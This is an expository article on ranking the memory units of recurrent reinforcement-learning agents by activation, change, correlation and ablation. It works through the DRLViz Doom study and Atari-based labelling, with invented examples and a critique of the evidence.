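# Ranking the recurrent units of a trained agent to find those that track meaningful features

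## Recurrent units and what it means to rank them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Many agents have a memory, which is a list of a few dozen to several thousand numbers that a neural network updates at every step and uses to choose the next action. Nobody gives these numbers a meaning in advance. Training shapes them in whatever way raises the reward, so a researcher who examines a trained agent finds a long list of unlabelled values. Ranking helps the researcher decide which ones to inspect. A formula called the ranking criterion scores each number, and the researcher studies those with the highest scores, hoping to find some that track something recognisable, such as the position of a ball or whether the agent already holds a key.

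Ranking recurrent units is part of explainable reinforcement learning, the study of why trained agents act as they do. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers from this field and finds that researchers don't agree on how to classify their methods. They also use different terms for a single number in an agent's memory, followed over time. It may be called a cell, a neuron, an element, a dimension or a channel, and the word "unit" covers them all.

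### Why an agent needs memory

An agent doesn't need memory if each observation contains everything relevant to its next move, as a chessboard nearly does. Most video games don't meet this condition. In Pong, where a player moves a paddle to return a ball, a single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015, *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*). An approaching ball and a receding ball can look the same but require different moves. A single observation leaves out even more in a first-person game. In *DRLViz*, Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) studied an agent for the shooter Doom that sees a 90-degree cone in front of it and has to collect four items in a fixed order. Picking up an item out of turn ends the game, so the agent has to remember what it has already collected, and it benefits from remembering where it saw the rest.

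Researchers call such an environment partially observable. The agent's best choice then depends on its history, the whole sequence of observations and actions so far, which grows with every step. A more compact alternative is the belief, the probability distribution over the environment's true states given the history. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) set out the known result that the belief is a sufficient statistic of the history, meaning that the agent can choose its best action from the belief alone. To update the belief at each step, one predicts the probability of each current state from the old belief and the last action, multiplies it by how likely the new observation is in that state, and rescales the results to sum to one.

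That calculation requires a model of the environment, which a learning agent usually lacks, and it becomes intractable when there are many states. A recurrent neural network also updates its memory step by step, but it learns its update rule from reward. Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether this memory comes to resemble the belief in two families of small problems, T-Maze and Mountain Hike, where they could compute or approximate the true belief. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whether or not the relation is linear. Over training, the memory carried more information about state variables that matter for good play and less about those that don't, and agents with higher mutual information also earned more reward.

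This is a good reason to expect recognisable quantities in an agent's memory, but a much weaker reason to expect one in any single unit, because the measurement was of the memory as a whole.

### How the network rewrites its memory

The hidden state h_t is the vector of all unit values at time step t. A recurrent network computes it from the previous hidden state and the current input x_t, usually a set of features that earlier layers have extracted from the screen:

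h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

The function f contains the learned weights and stays the same at every step. In the simplest version, the network multiplies the old hidden state and the new input each by a weight matrix, adds the results and squashes each sum into the range from −1 to 1. The network therefore recomputes every unit from the whole hidden state and input at each step, and networks of this kind are hard to train to hold a value for long. Gates, which make this easier, are numbers between 0 and 1 that scale how much of a signal passes through. The network computes one for each unit at every step from the input and the previous hidden state.

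The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, blends old and new:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

Here ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry, h̃_t is a candidate for the new hidden state, and z_t is the update gate. A separate reset gate controls how much of the old hidden state enters the candidate. A unit at 0.8 with a candidate of −0.4 and an update gate of 0.25 moves to 0.5. It would stay at 0.8 for as long as the update gate was zero.

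The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps two vectors, a longer-lasting cell state c_t and the hidden state that the network derives from it:

c_t = F_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + I_t ⊙ g_t,  h_t = O_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The forget gate F_t sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate I_t sets how much of the new content g_t is added, and the output gate O_t sets how much of the result passes to the hidden state. The function tanh maps its input to the range from −1 to 1. A unit can hold a value in its cell state for hundreds of steps while a closed output gate keeps its hidden-state value near zero, so the same unit may rank high by cell state and low by hidden state.

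The hidden state then has to become an action. In the simplest design each possible action a receives a score, the weighted sum of all unit values plus a constant:

score_a = w_{a,1} h_{t,1} + … + w_{a,n} h_{t,n} + b_a

The numbers w are the readout weights. A unit can affect behaviour directly, through its readout weights, or indirectly, by altering what the other units hold at the next step. Some agents treat the scores as estimates of future reward and take the action with the highest score. Others pass the scores through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The Doom agent of Jaunet and colleagues has a GRU with 128 units and a softmax over five movements. It tried less likely movements during training and afterwards always took the most probable one.

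### The record and what one can compute from it

Most rankings start from the same kind of data. The researcher lets the trained agent play and writes down the hidden state at each step, which gives a table of T rows (time steps) and n columns (units). For the Doom agent one episode can last 525 steps, so its table can hold 67,200 numbers. The order of the columns carries no meaning for the network, and a researcher can rearrange them without losing anything. A game variable, meaning any known quantity of the environment, can stand beside them as an extra column. An invented record with four steps and three units is enough to show how the main measures work:

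| Time step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Key held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Variance measures how much a unit's value moves around its average m. It is the average squared difference between the unit's values and m. The variance is 0.81 for unit 1, 0.01 for unit 2 and zero for unit 3.

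Pearson correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together along a straight line. For a unit h and a game variable y with averages m and ȳ, it is

r = Σ (h_t − m)(y_t − ȳ) / √( Σ (h_t − m)² · Σ (y_t − ȳ)² )

and it runs from −1 to 1. Unit 2 correlates perfectly with the key (r = 1) despite its tiny movements, unit 1 not at all (r = 0), and for the motionless unit 3 the formula divides by zero. Because r registers only straight-line relations, a unit that peaks when a ball crosses the middle of the screen and falls off equally on both sides may score near zero against the ball's position.

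Ablation instead measures what changes when the researcher holds a unit at a fixed value. Suppose the readout weights for the action "open the door" are 0, 5 and 1. Setting unit 3 to zero lowers that action's score by 0.8 at every step. Setting unit 2 to zero shifts it by 0.5, and setting unit 1 to zero has no direct effect. If the researcher fixes each unit at its own average rather than at zero, unit 3 has no effect, since it was always at its average, and unit 2 has the largest. In a full test, the agent plays whole episodes with the unit fixed, and the researcher compares its actions or reward with those of the intact agent.

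A linear probe uses all the columns at once. It is a linear classifier or regression trained on part of the record to predict a game variable from the hidden state, then tested on the rest. In *concept neurons*, Carvalho did the equivalent for text, training a logistic regression on the cell states of an LSTM to predict parts of speech. An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum of the units can recover the variable, but not that any single unit holds it. The variable may have a distributed representation, meaning that it is carried by a pattern over many units, in which case a search through individual columns can miss it.

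### Three families of criteria

In the invented record, unit 1 ranks first by variance, unit 2 by correlation with the key, and unit 3 by ablation to zero. The rankings differ because they use different measures, each from a different family of ranking criteria.

One family of criteria uses only the units' activations. Examples are variance and the measures of activity and change over time that the Doom researchers used to order their units. These criteria need no labels and almost no computation. Jaunet and colleagues defend them by arguing that modern training methods, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights, make it very unlikely that an unused feature will show high activation. This argument is plausible, but it only addresses whether the network uses a unit for anything. A highly active unit may help estimate future reward or maintain other units, and have little to do with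 the agent's next action.

Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, also worked without labels, but used artificial signals instead of the record. They took single LSTM units, with their own weights, out of a trained network and fed each one an input that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through, then a sine wave. They ranked the units by the size and speed of the response. They compared the rankings with ablation on four sequential datasets and report that some of the scores pick out units that contribute significantly to the output. However, an isolated unit receives nothing from its neighbours, so the method approximates only part of what the unit does in the network.

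Another family of ranking methods compares each unit's activations with known game variables. The score is either a correlation or a selectivity, which is the difference between the unit's response when some condition holds and when it does not. A high score suggests what the unit may represent. However, these methods can find only variables the researcher chose to test, and a unit may track a variable that the agent never uses.

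The remaining family of criteria measures a unit's effect on the action or on performance. It includes ablation, criteria based on readout weights, and criteria based on gradients, which estimate how much an action's probability would change if a unit's value changed slightly. These criteria come closest to measuring what drives the agent, but they don't show what a unit tracks, if anything. For example, unit 3 in the invented record raises one score by a constant amount but tracks nothing.

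### The search for readable units in text models

Much of the early interest in finding readable units in recurrent networks came from work on language. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs with up to three layers of up to 512 units each to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel source code. To see what a unit did, they coloured each character of a passage by tanh(c), the unit's squashed cell-state value, from red at −1 to blue at +1. Some units showed clear patterns. One switched on only inside quotation marks. Another tracked line length, starting high at the beginning of each line and decaying with each character until the line ended. Others followed the indentation of code or switched on inside comments.

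The quotation unit stayed active through a passage of about 230 characters, although training propagated errors back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such units form on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones. They also found that the LSTM predicts line breaks much better than a statistical model that uses the previous 20 characters, which is consistent with the LSTM having a unit that counts line length. They did not switch that unit off to test whether the predictions got worse, so the evidence that it contributes to them is circumstantial.

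They also didn't rank the units. They found the readable ones by looking, and the paper gives no figure for how many there were. Karpathy informally estimated at the time that about 5% were readable, and he couldn't interpret a large portion of the rest. At that rate, a 512-unit layer has about 25 readable units among nearly 500 others, so finding them by eye is slow.

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) is an interactive tool for inspecting units more systematically. The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold. The tool selects the units that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase and, if the user wishes, below it just before and after. It then searches the whole dataset for other passages in which many of the same units are on, and lists the 50 best matches. If the matches share a property with the original phrase, the user has a hypothesis about what those units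 encode. In a 650-unit LSTM trained on newspaper text, selecting a noun phrase returned almost only noun phrases. LSTMVis therefore ranks passages and selects units as an unranked set. Strobelt and colleagues tried automatic methods for narrowing down the units but dropped them because the results became harder to interpret. They also found cell states easier to work with than hidden states.

Strobelt and colleagues found that individual units rarely had a clear meaning in text and genetic sequences, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. In an LSTM trained on the chords of pop and rock songs, single units could be quite meaningful, and some switched on at the start of a standard progression and off when it resolved. Strobelt and colleagues connect the difference to the more regular long-term structure of the music. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017),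 which presents a similar tool called RNNVis, treats the many-to-many relation between units and words, in which a unit responds to many words and a word affects many units, as an obstacle in its own right.

### What changes when the network is an agent

In the same year that the quotation unit was reported, Hausknecht and Stone interpreted single units in an LSTM agent that played Pong. They gave the agent one frame at a time and blanked each frame with a probability of one half, so it could work out the ball's motion only from memory. They then looked for the sequences of play that activated individual units most strongly. One unit peaked when the agent missed the ball, another when the ball bounced off a paddle, and a third when it bounced off a wall. These three units were samples, presented as pictures, and they don't show how many of the others would have had as clear a pattern.

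An agent's simulator provides exact labels for what is happening, which a text model lacks. To test whether a unit in a text model tracks grammar, someone has to annotate sentences, and annotators must first agree on the categories. A simulator already stores the state of its world as numbers. The complete state of an Atari 2600 game, for example, fits into 128 bytes of memory, and a researcher who knows which byte holds the ball's position can read it at every frame and compare it with the units' activations.

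Ranking an agent's units is difficult because its policy, its rule for choosing actions, determines which histories it meets and how often, whereas *War and Peace* is the same text for every network that reads it. If a skilled agent never walks into lava, a unit that would respond to lava stays constant, and ranking by variance puts it last. If the agent always turns left after picking up the key, every unit that tracks the key also correlates with left turns, and no amount of further play under the same policy will separate the two. Ablation has a related problem, because an agent with one unit fixed may take a different turn at the first corner and then meet situations that the intact agent never did, so the records of their play no longer match step by step.

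## A Doom agent: ordering units by activity and change over time

DRLViz is an interactive tool for examining the memory of a trained agent. Jaunet and colleagues developed it over seven months, during which they met 12 times with three researchers who train such agents. These researchers had been replaying videos of their agents to get a sense of the strategy. They also printed the network's internal values as text, sometimes only for the steps when an item was in view, and searched them by hand for anything unusual. DRLViz shows the same values as a picture whose rows the user can sort.

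### The task and the agent

In the Doom task, the agent has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a soul-sphere (a floating orb), in that order and by as short a path as it can find. The episode ends after 525 steps if it hasn't finished. The items' positions and the agent's starting position and direction differ between episodes.

At each step the network receives a colour image of 112 by 64 pixels. Three convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the image to detect visual features, reduce it to 32 grids of 10 by 4 numbers. Another layer condenses these into the input for the 128-unit GRU. Training used advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which the network outputs action probabilities (the actor) and an estimate of future reward (the critic). Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it turns out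 worse. This procedure does not reward the network for keeping one fact in one unit. Sixteen copies of the agent played in parallel, over 5 million frames.

### The heat map

Jaunet and colleagues recorded 20 episodes of the trained agent. DRLViz draws the hidden states of one episode as a heat map, with one row for each unit and time running from left to right. Positive values are orange, negative values are blue and values near zero are grey. A unit that switches on and stays on appears as a long stripe of one colour.

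Timelines below the heat map show quantities from the simulator or the agent's output, including the agent's health, when it picks something up, whether an item is in view and at what angle, how much the agent has been turning, and how evenly it spreads probability over its actions. The user can drag a timeline onto the heat map and look for rows that follow it. The tool doesn't sort the units by how well they follow a timeline, so the user has to judge matches by eye.

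Another view shows each time step as a dot, placed using t-SNE, a method that arranges long vectors on a plane so that similar ones tend to lie close together. The user can select time steps by drawing a loop around their dots, or by choosing a stretch of the agent's path on a map or an interval on the timeline. In one episode, more units were active during an interval when the agent faced health packs than during one when it faced a dead end. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that the additional units may encode something about health packs.

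Two units with the same pattern may start out a hundred rows apart, so DRLViz has a menu of criteria for reordering the rows.

### The four criteria

Let h_{t,i} be the value of unit i at time step t, let n be the number of steps in the episode and let k be the number of steps in an interval that the user has selected. The menu contains these four scores:

ACTIVATION_i = Σ_{t=1}^{n} |h_{t,i}|

CHANGE_i = Σ_{t=1}^{n−1} |h_{t,i} − h_{t+1,i}|

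STABLE_i = 1 / CHANGE_i

SIMILAR_i = | (1/n) Σ_{t=1}^{n−1} h_{t,i} − (1/k) Σ_{t=1}^{k−1} h_{t,j} |

Jaunet's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics* (2022), gives the same formulas, and both need their absolute-value bars. Without the bars, positive and negative values would cancel in ACTIVATION. CHANGE would reduce to the difference between the first and last values, because the sum would add and subtract every intermediate value once. A unit that swung back and forth all episode and ended where it began would then score zero for CHANGE.

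For a GRU, CHANGE has a fairly direct meaning. Rearranging the update rule gives

h_t − h_{t−1} = z_t ⊙ (h̃_t − h_{t−1})

so a unit changes only when its update gate is open and the candidate differs from the value it already holds. CHANGE adds up how much the network rewrites the unit over the episode. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that units with a high CHANGE score may be the ones the network uses most, and that units with a high ACTIVATION score may be the most involved in decisions. Neither formula establishes this. Both leave out the readout weights, and a network may depend on a unit precisely because it holds one fact for a long time without being rewritten. They considered ranking by gradients instead, which would have tied units more directly to the chosen action, but they wanted to follow decisions over a whole episode. They also pointed to the quotation unit in Karpathy's text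 model, whose pattern outlasted the stretch over which gradients travelled in training.

STABLE reverses the order of CHANGE. Its formula is undefined for a unit whose activation never changes, but such a unit belongs at the top of the STABLE ranking.

Jaunet and colleagues describe SIMILAR in two incompatible ways. In their table of criteria, it picks out units whose average activation during the selected interval differs from their average outside it. In the text, it shows units with constant activations during the interval. A unit that stays at 0.8 for the whole episode fits only the description in the text. The formula matches the table, except that it compares the interval with the whole episode rather than with the steps outside the interval. This doesn't affect the ranking. If the interval covers k of the episode's n steps, and a unit averages a inside it and b outside it, the unit's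 average over the episode is (k/n)a + (1 − k/n)b, which differs from a by (1 − k/n)(b − a). Every unit's score therefore shrinks by the same factor. In the formula, the index j is undefined and presumably stands for the same unit i, and each sum stops one step short of the number that divides it. The name is also confusing, because a high score for SIMILAR marks a unit that behaves differently during the interval.

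The menu also has an ordering based on a one-dimensional t-SNE of the units' absolute values. It puts units with similar activity next to each other, which helps reveal duplicates, but it doesn't rank them. The user can apply any ordering to the whole episode or to a selected interval, and DRLViz keeps the ordering when the user switches to another episode.

### A flag, a jitter and a constant

An invented 500-step episode with three units shows how much these scores can differ for the same unit. The flag unit is 0 for the first 250 steps and 0.9 for the last 250, as it might be if it recorded that the agent had picked up a health pack. The jitter unit alternates between +0.3 and −0.3 at every step, and the constant unit stays at 0.8.

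| Unit | ACTIVATION | CHANGE | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 225 | 0.9 | 0.2025 |
| Jitter | 150 | 299.4 | 0.09 |
| Constant | 400 | 0 | 0 |

Of these three units, only the flag carries information about what has happened in the episode. ACTIVATION ranks the constant unit first, because 500 steps at 0.8 add up to 400. CHANGE ranks the jitter unit first, because its value moves by 0.6 at each of 499 transitions. STABLE also ranks the constant unit first. Only variance ranks the flag first, and DRLViz does not offer it as an ordering.

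The flag ranks second under the other criteria, but it could rank much lower among 128 units. CHANGE is especially unfavourable to flags because activations stay between −1 and 1, so a unit that flips once and otherwise holds still can't score more than 2, however important the event it records. A unit alternating between +0.01 and −0.01 would score 9.98.

Variance can also rank a useful unit too low. A flag that takes the value a for a fraction p of the episode and is otherwise zero has a variance of a²p(1 − p), which is largest when the flag is on half the time. If the flag in the example were on for fewer than 64 of the 500 steps, or for more than 436, it would rank below the jitter unit. A flag that is on this briefly is quite plausible in the Doom task, because an agent that finds the soul-sphere soon after the health pack only has to remember for a few steps that it has the health pack.

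Variance also ignores the order of a unit's values. A unit that alternated between 0 and 0.9 at every step would have the same variance as the flag, 0.2025. CHANGE separates the two, with a score of 449.1 for the alternating unit and 0.9 for the flag. A researcher could use both scores to look for units with high variance and low CHANGE, which make large but rare changes.

A well-chosen interval helps even more. Suppose the user selects the last 250 steps. The flag's average is 0.45 over the episode and 0.9 in the interval, so SIMILAR gives it a score of 0.45 (ignoring the missing last terms of the sums). The jitter and constant units both score zero. STABLE, on the same interval, ranks the flag and the constant unit equally, since neither changes during those steps. However, to choose the interval, the user must already suspect when something happened.

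### What three experts found

Jaunet and colleagues asked three researchers with experience in building such agents to try DRLViz. Each first saw a ten-minute demonstration on a simpler Doom scenario. They then explored recordings of the four-item agent for 35 minutes while thinking aloud, and finished with a questionnaire and a discussion.

Expert 1 selected the interval from one step after the agent picked up the health pack until it reached the soul-sphere. He sorted the units by CHANGE and replayed the interval. Two units were blue throughout and grey for nearly all the rest of the episode. He called them flags and took them to mean that the agent had the health pack and should now look for the soul-sphere.

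CHANGE probably didn't bring these units to the top. A unit that holds its value through an interval scores close to zero on CHANGE over that interval, so it should rank near the bottom of the list. The paper doesn't give the two units' positions, and the expert may have noticed them just because they formed matching stripes. Their timing also complicates his reading. Both became active four steps before the agent picked up the health pack, so their activation couldn't have been a record of the pickup. It may have indicated that the agent was about to reach the health pack or was already turning to its next objective.

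Expert 2 sorted by STABLE and found a unit that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until the agent had collected both the red armour and the health pack. He read it as a flag for having seen the health pack, because its activity didn't depend on which items the agent had collected so far. But a unit that recorded only this shouldn't switch off later. Its behaviour fits better with a narrower reading, that the agent has seen the health pack and still has something to collect before moving on.

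Expert 3 began by circling a cluster of dots in the t-SNE view. The dots corresponded to a continuous stretch of time, from the start of the episode until the green armour came into view. He sorted the units by STABLE over this stretch and noticed one that was blue until the green armour appeared and orange for the rest of the episode. He first interpreted this unit as tracking whether the agent had seen the green armour.

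Expert 3 then looked at the same unit in other episodes. In one, the unit started out grey with no armour in view, whereas the first episode had begun with the red armour in view. In another, the green armour was visible from the start, and the unit was orange throughout. He now concluded that the unit encoded whether the agent had seen an armour, not just the green one. But after the agent collected the green armour, the unit stayed orange even with the red armour in view, so he added that it also encoded whether the agent had collected the green armour.

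| Situation | Value of the unit |
|---|---|
| No armour in view at the start | Near zero |
| Red armour in view, green armour not yet seen | Negative |
| Green armour in view | Positive |
| Green armour collected, red armour in view | Positive |

The revision shows how easy it is to mislabel a unit from a single episode. The unit seemed to have two states until an episode with a different starting view showed the difference between "no armour yet" and "red armour first". The revised interpretation is also based on only a few replays.

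The sign of this unit also matters, but ACTIVATION discards it. A unit at −0.8 for half of a 500-step episode and at +0.8 for the other half would have an ACTIVATION of 400, the same as the constant unit in the invented example. Its variance would be 0.64, while the constant unit's variance would be zero. Jaunet and colleagues used different colours for positive and negative values in the heat map because the two signs of one unit may lead to different decisions.

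The experts also drew conclusions about what the agent doesn't remember. Expert 1 saw the agent turn right for almost 15 steps to get out of a dead end and later return to the same place, so he inferred that its memory contained no record of the dead end. Expert 2 watched an episode in which the agent came across the soul-sphere before it had the red armour. The saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the network, showed no response to the soul-sphere, and the hidden state didn't visibly change. When the agent met the soul-sphere again after collecting the first three items, both responded.

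All three experts concluded that the agent deals with one item at a time and stores only which items it has collected, not where it saw the others. The evidence for the first claim is reasonable, but the second is harder to accept. The units that Experts 2 and 3 found seemed to respond to items the agent had seen, not just to items it had collected, and information about positions could be spread across many units. A linear probe trained to predict the soul-sphere's position from all 128 units would have been a more direct test, but the study doesn't report one.

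Experts 2 and 3 used STABLE because they expected it to highlight units that differed from the rest and matched the selected interval. Expert 1 preferred CHANGE because he thought changing units carried information about the interval. These preferences don't show which criterion works best. All the experts considered the reordering effective, but nobody compared it with an arbitrary order or counted how many units each expert inspected before finding a readable one. The share of the 128 units that were readable is therefore unknown.

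Expert 1 was also far from independent, because he had designed the agent and the navigation task and was the main collaborator in designing and building DRLViz. In *Transparency and Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaunet writes that the three experts came from his own laboratory and took no part in the tool's design. This conflicts with the DRLViz paper, which places them in two laboratories and explicitly describes Expert 1's role. Jaunet adds that early reviewers considered the evaluation a weak point.

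Jaunet and colleagues acknowledge that DRLViz can't confirm or refute the experts' interpretations and that this requires other methods, such as statistical tests. Much of the necessary data was already available, because the file format published with their code stores the objects in view, the agent's position and its accumulated score alongside the hidden state at every step. With 20 recorded episodes, one could have counted how often Expert 3's unit was positive before and after the agent saw the green armour. The experts' reading of units as flags remains a hypothesis without such a count and an experiment that switches the units off.

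### Keeping the most active half

During the study, the experts noticed that several units were almost always inactive and that others duplicated each other. Jaunet attributes this partly to researchers choosing the memory size by hand and tending to make it large, so that it doesn't limit what the agent can learn. If many units are superfluous, removing them should do little harm.

Jaunet and colleagues tested this with a different agent on an easier task. In the "health gathering supreme" scenario, the agent loses 8 points of health every 8 steps and has to stay alive until step 525. A health pack restores 20 points, up to a maximum of 100, and a poison vial costs 30. This agent had 512 units. The researchers ranked them by ACTIVATION, kept the top 256 and multiplied the others by zero at each step, without retraining the network. They report averages over 100 episodes:

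| Memory | Steps survived | Health packs | Poison vials | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 units | 503.98 | 37.56 | 4.28 | 81.47 |
| Top 256 by ACTIVATION | 493.92 | 37.88 | 4.66 | 81.61 |

The agent with half its memory survived about 2% fewer steps than the full agent. It collected slightly more health packs and about 9% more poison. In replays, Jaunet found its actions a little more erratic, which may explain the extra poison. The 525-step limit also makes the two survival figures look closer than they might without it. On average, the full agent fell 21 steps short of the limit and the reduced agent 31, but the paper gives no measure of spread, so we can't tell whether the difference is due to chance.

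Jaunet and colleagues infer that the agent has at least 256 non-essential units, which is a fair description of the result for this agent and task if "non-essential" allows for a small loss. The result is much weaker evidence that ACTIVATION identifies the essential units, because the reported table has no comparison with an agent that keeps a random half of its units or the bottom half. If random halves had worked equally well, the result would have pointed to redundancy throughout the memory and would not have supported the ranking. If the bottom half had worked as well as the top half, ACTIVATION would have been useless for choosing units on this task.

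The way the test removes units also makes a good result more likely. Setting a unit to zero changes it by its absolute value, and ACTIVATION is the sum of those absolute values, so the bottom half by ACTIVATION is the half whose removal changes the recorded hidden states least. This small change did little harm, but one might expect that even if small activations mattered as much as large ones in proportion to their size.

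The task leaves room for error, since the agent's health averaged above 80. It also requires less memory than collecting four items in order, because an agent can do well by heading for whatever health pack it sees. The result doesn't show what would have happened to the four-item agent if the same method had removed its flags.

### A smaller memory and a different choice of units

*What if we Reduce the Memory of an Artificial Doom Player?* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019), an interactive web article, addresses that question more directly. It uses the same four-item task, with an agent that has only 32 units. During training, the agent received a reward of 0.5 for each item collected in the right order and a penalty of 0.25 for a wrong one. Readers can choose which units to erase and watch how the agent then moves through the level. The network multiplies its memory by a list of ones and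 zeros before each decision, so the erased units stay at zero for the whole episode.

Readers of the article can select units by hand or use automatic strategies, such as keeping the most active or the most changing units. Jaunet reports that the best reduction combined the top quarter of units by CHANGE (eight of the 32) with some that the researchers picked by hand. The activation patterns of the hand-picked units suggested a connection with the last item, which the agent had struggled to reach in earlier reductions.

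A flag's low CHANGE score would explain why the automatic selection needed this help. To find the soul-sphere, the agent might need a unit that switches once, after the third item, and then holds its value, yet that unit would rank below any that fluctuates constantly. But Jaunet doesn't give the hand-picked units' CHANGE scores, their number, or performance figures for the different reductions. The agent may have improved simply because it kept more of its memory.

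## Atari agents: sorting units by metrics and by correlation with the game

The experts who tried DRLViz could sort an agent's units but had no way to test their interpretations of them. *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes DRLIVE (Deep Reinforcement Learning Interactive Visual Explorer), a tool that allows such tests on recurrent agents that play Atari games. Its user can change what the agent sees on the screen and observe the effect on the units.

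### Sorting units, then altering the screen

Wang and colleagues start from the idea that such an agent extracts static information from the current screen and uses its recurrent units to memorise dynamic information. In Breakout, where a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, the positions of the ball and the remaining bricks are static information in this sense, while the ball's direction is dynamic, as in Pong.

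DRLIVE summarises long episodes so the user can find a stretch worth studying. It also sorts the units of the hidden state and the cell state by several metrics. Sorting both states is useful because the same LSTM unit can rank differently in each. The user then alters the screen to find out what a highly ranked unit has captured or memorised.

Altering the screen can help test whether a unit tracks a feature. Suppose a unit's value rises and falls with the ball's horizontal position. One can run the network twice from the same memory, once on the original screen and once with the ball moved left, and compare the unit's values. If the unit tracks the ball, its value should change, whereas erasing a distant brick should make little difference. Testing for a memorised quantity is harder. A unit that holds the ball's direction depends on several screens, so moving the ball in only one of them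 creates an impossible jump rather than a new direction. The unit's value may also change just because the edited screen looks unlike anything in the agent's training.

Wang and colleagues report that studies with several deep learning experts found the tool effective. Their abstract doesn't specify the metrics, the units the experts singled out or the results of altering the screen. It supports the modest conclusion that sorting units and altering the screen can lead experts to units they consider interpretable, but gives no reason to prefer one metric over another.

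Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) interviewed specialists in reinforcement learning before building VISITOR, a tool for exploring and comparing agents. The specialists generally did not expect great benefits from analysing individual activations, so VISITOR shows how similar whole internal states are to each other. Their expectation did not come from a trial, and none of them regularly used explanation tools. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes DRLViz and DRLIVE as tools for recurrent agents and VISITOR as a more general framework.

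### Labels from the console's memory

A researcher can rank all the units by their correlations with the game variables instead of judging by eye what each unit tracks.

The labels for these variables must come from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which carry no names. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) worked out what many of the bytes mean in 22 games by consulting source code and commented disassemblies, which are readable reconstructions of a game's program. Their software returns the labels at every frame. It covers just over 300 variables in total, but the number varies a lot by game. Pong has six (the position of each paddle, the ball's two coordinates and two variables for the score or display). Breakout has 35, mostly because individual bricks have their own labels.

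Pong's list of labels doesn't include the ball's velocity, which an agent that sees one frame at a time needs memory to work out. The researcher has to calculate it by subtracting the ball's position in the previous frame from its current position. Some other labels need converting before a correlation makes sense. The room number in Montezuma's Revenge, for example, is a name rather than a quantity, so one can replace it with a separate yes-or-no variable for each room.

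The labels come from the console's memory, not the picture, so they remain available when the agent can't see an object. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023) uses them to test networks on partly hidden games. Its method reaches a mean accuracy of about 66%, compared with about 38% for a network trained directly on the labels.

Anand and colleagues also used their labels to score whole networks rather than to rank units. They trained linear probes on the output of image-processing networks and measured each probe's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On Breakout, the average F1 was 0.17 for always guessing the most common value, 0.51 for a network with random weights, and 0.94 for a network trained on the labels.

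The random network's score shows why a ranking of recurrent units needs a control. Information about the screen passes through a network even if it is untrained, so a unit may correlate with the ball merely because its input contains the ball. A good control is to feed the same recorded frames to an untrained copy of the agent and rank its units too. If the best units in both networks correlate with the ball equally well, the correlation doesn't show that training produced a ball-tracking unit.

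### From labels to a ranking

For unit i and variable j, the researcher computes the Pearson correlation r_ij over all recorded frames. With 512 units and 10 variables, this gives a table of 5,120 correlations. To find the units that best track the ball's horizontal position, the researcher sorts that variable's column by the absolute value of r. The sign doesn't matter for the ranking, because a unit whose activation falls steadily as the ball moves right carries the same information as one whose activation rises.

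A memory unit may match the past better than the present. To allow for this, the researcher shifts the game variable by k frames before correlating:

r_ij(k) = correlation of h_{t,i} with y_{t−k,j}

If a unit holds the ball's position from three frames ago, its correlation should peak at k = 3. A peak at a negative k means that the unit correlates best with a later position, which could happen if the network used the ball's position and velocity to predict where the ball is going. The exact peak can be hard to locate because the ball hardly moves between frames, so neighbouring lags give almost the same correlation. Trying every lag from −20 to 20 also increases the number of comparisons from 5,120 to 209,920.

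Many interesting variables are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a brick is still there or whether the ball has just hit the paddle. Coding "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 lets one use the same formula, which then simplifies to

r = (M₁ − M₀)/s · √(p(1 − p))

where M₁ and M₀ are the unit's averages when the answer is yes and no, s is its standard deviation over all frames, and p is the share of frames with a yes. The factor √(p(1 − p)) makes the score depend on how common the event is. Suppose a unit rises by three times its usual noise whenever an event occurs. If the event occupies half of all frames, r is 0.83. If it occupies 2% of them, r is only 0.39, although the unit responds just as clearly.

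Ranking by r therefore puts detectors of rare events too low. In Pong, for example, Hausknecht and Stone found units that peaked when the ball hit a paddle or a wall. Dividing M₁ − M₀ by the noise within each condition, instead of by s, removes this bias. But a single unusual event could then produce a high score by chance, so the researcher also has to check that the event occurred often enough.

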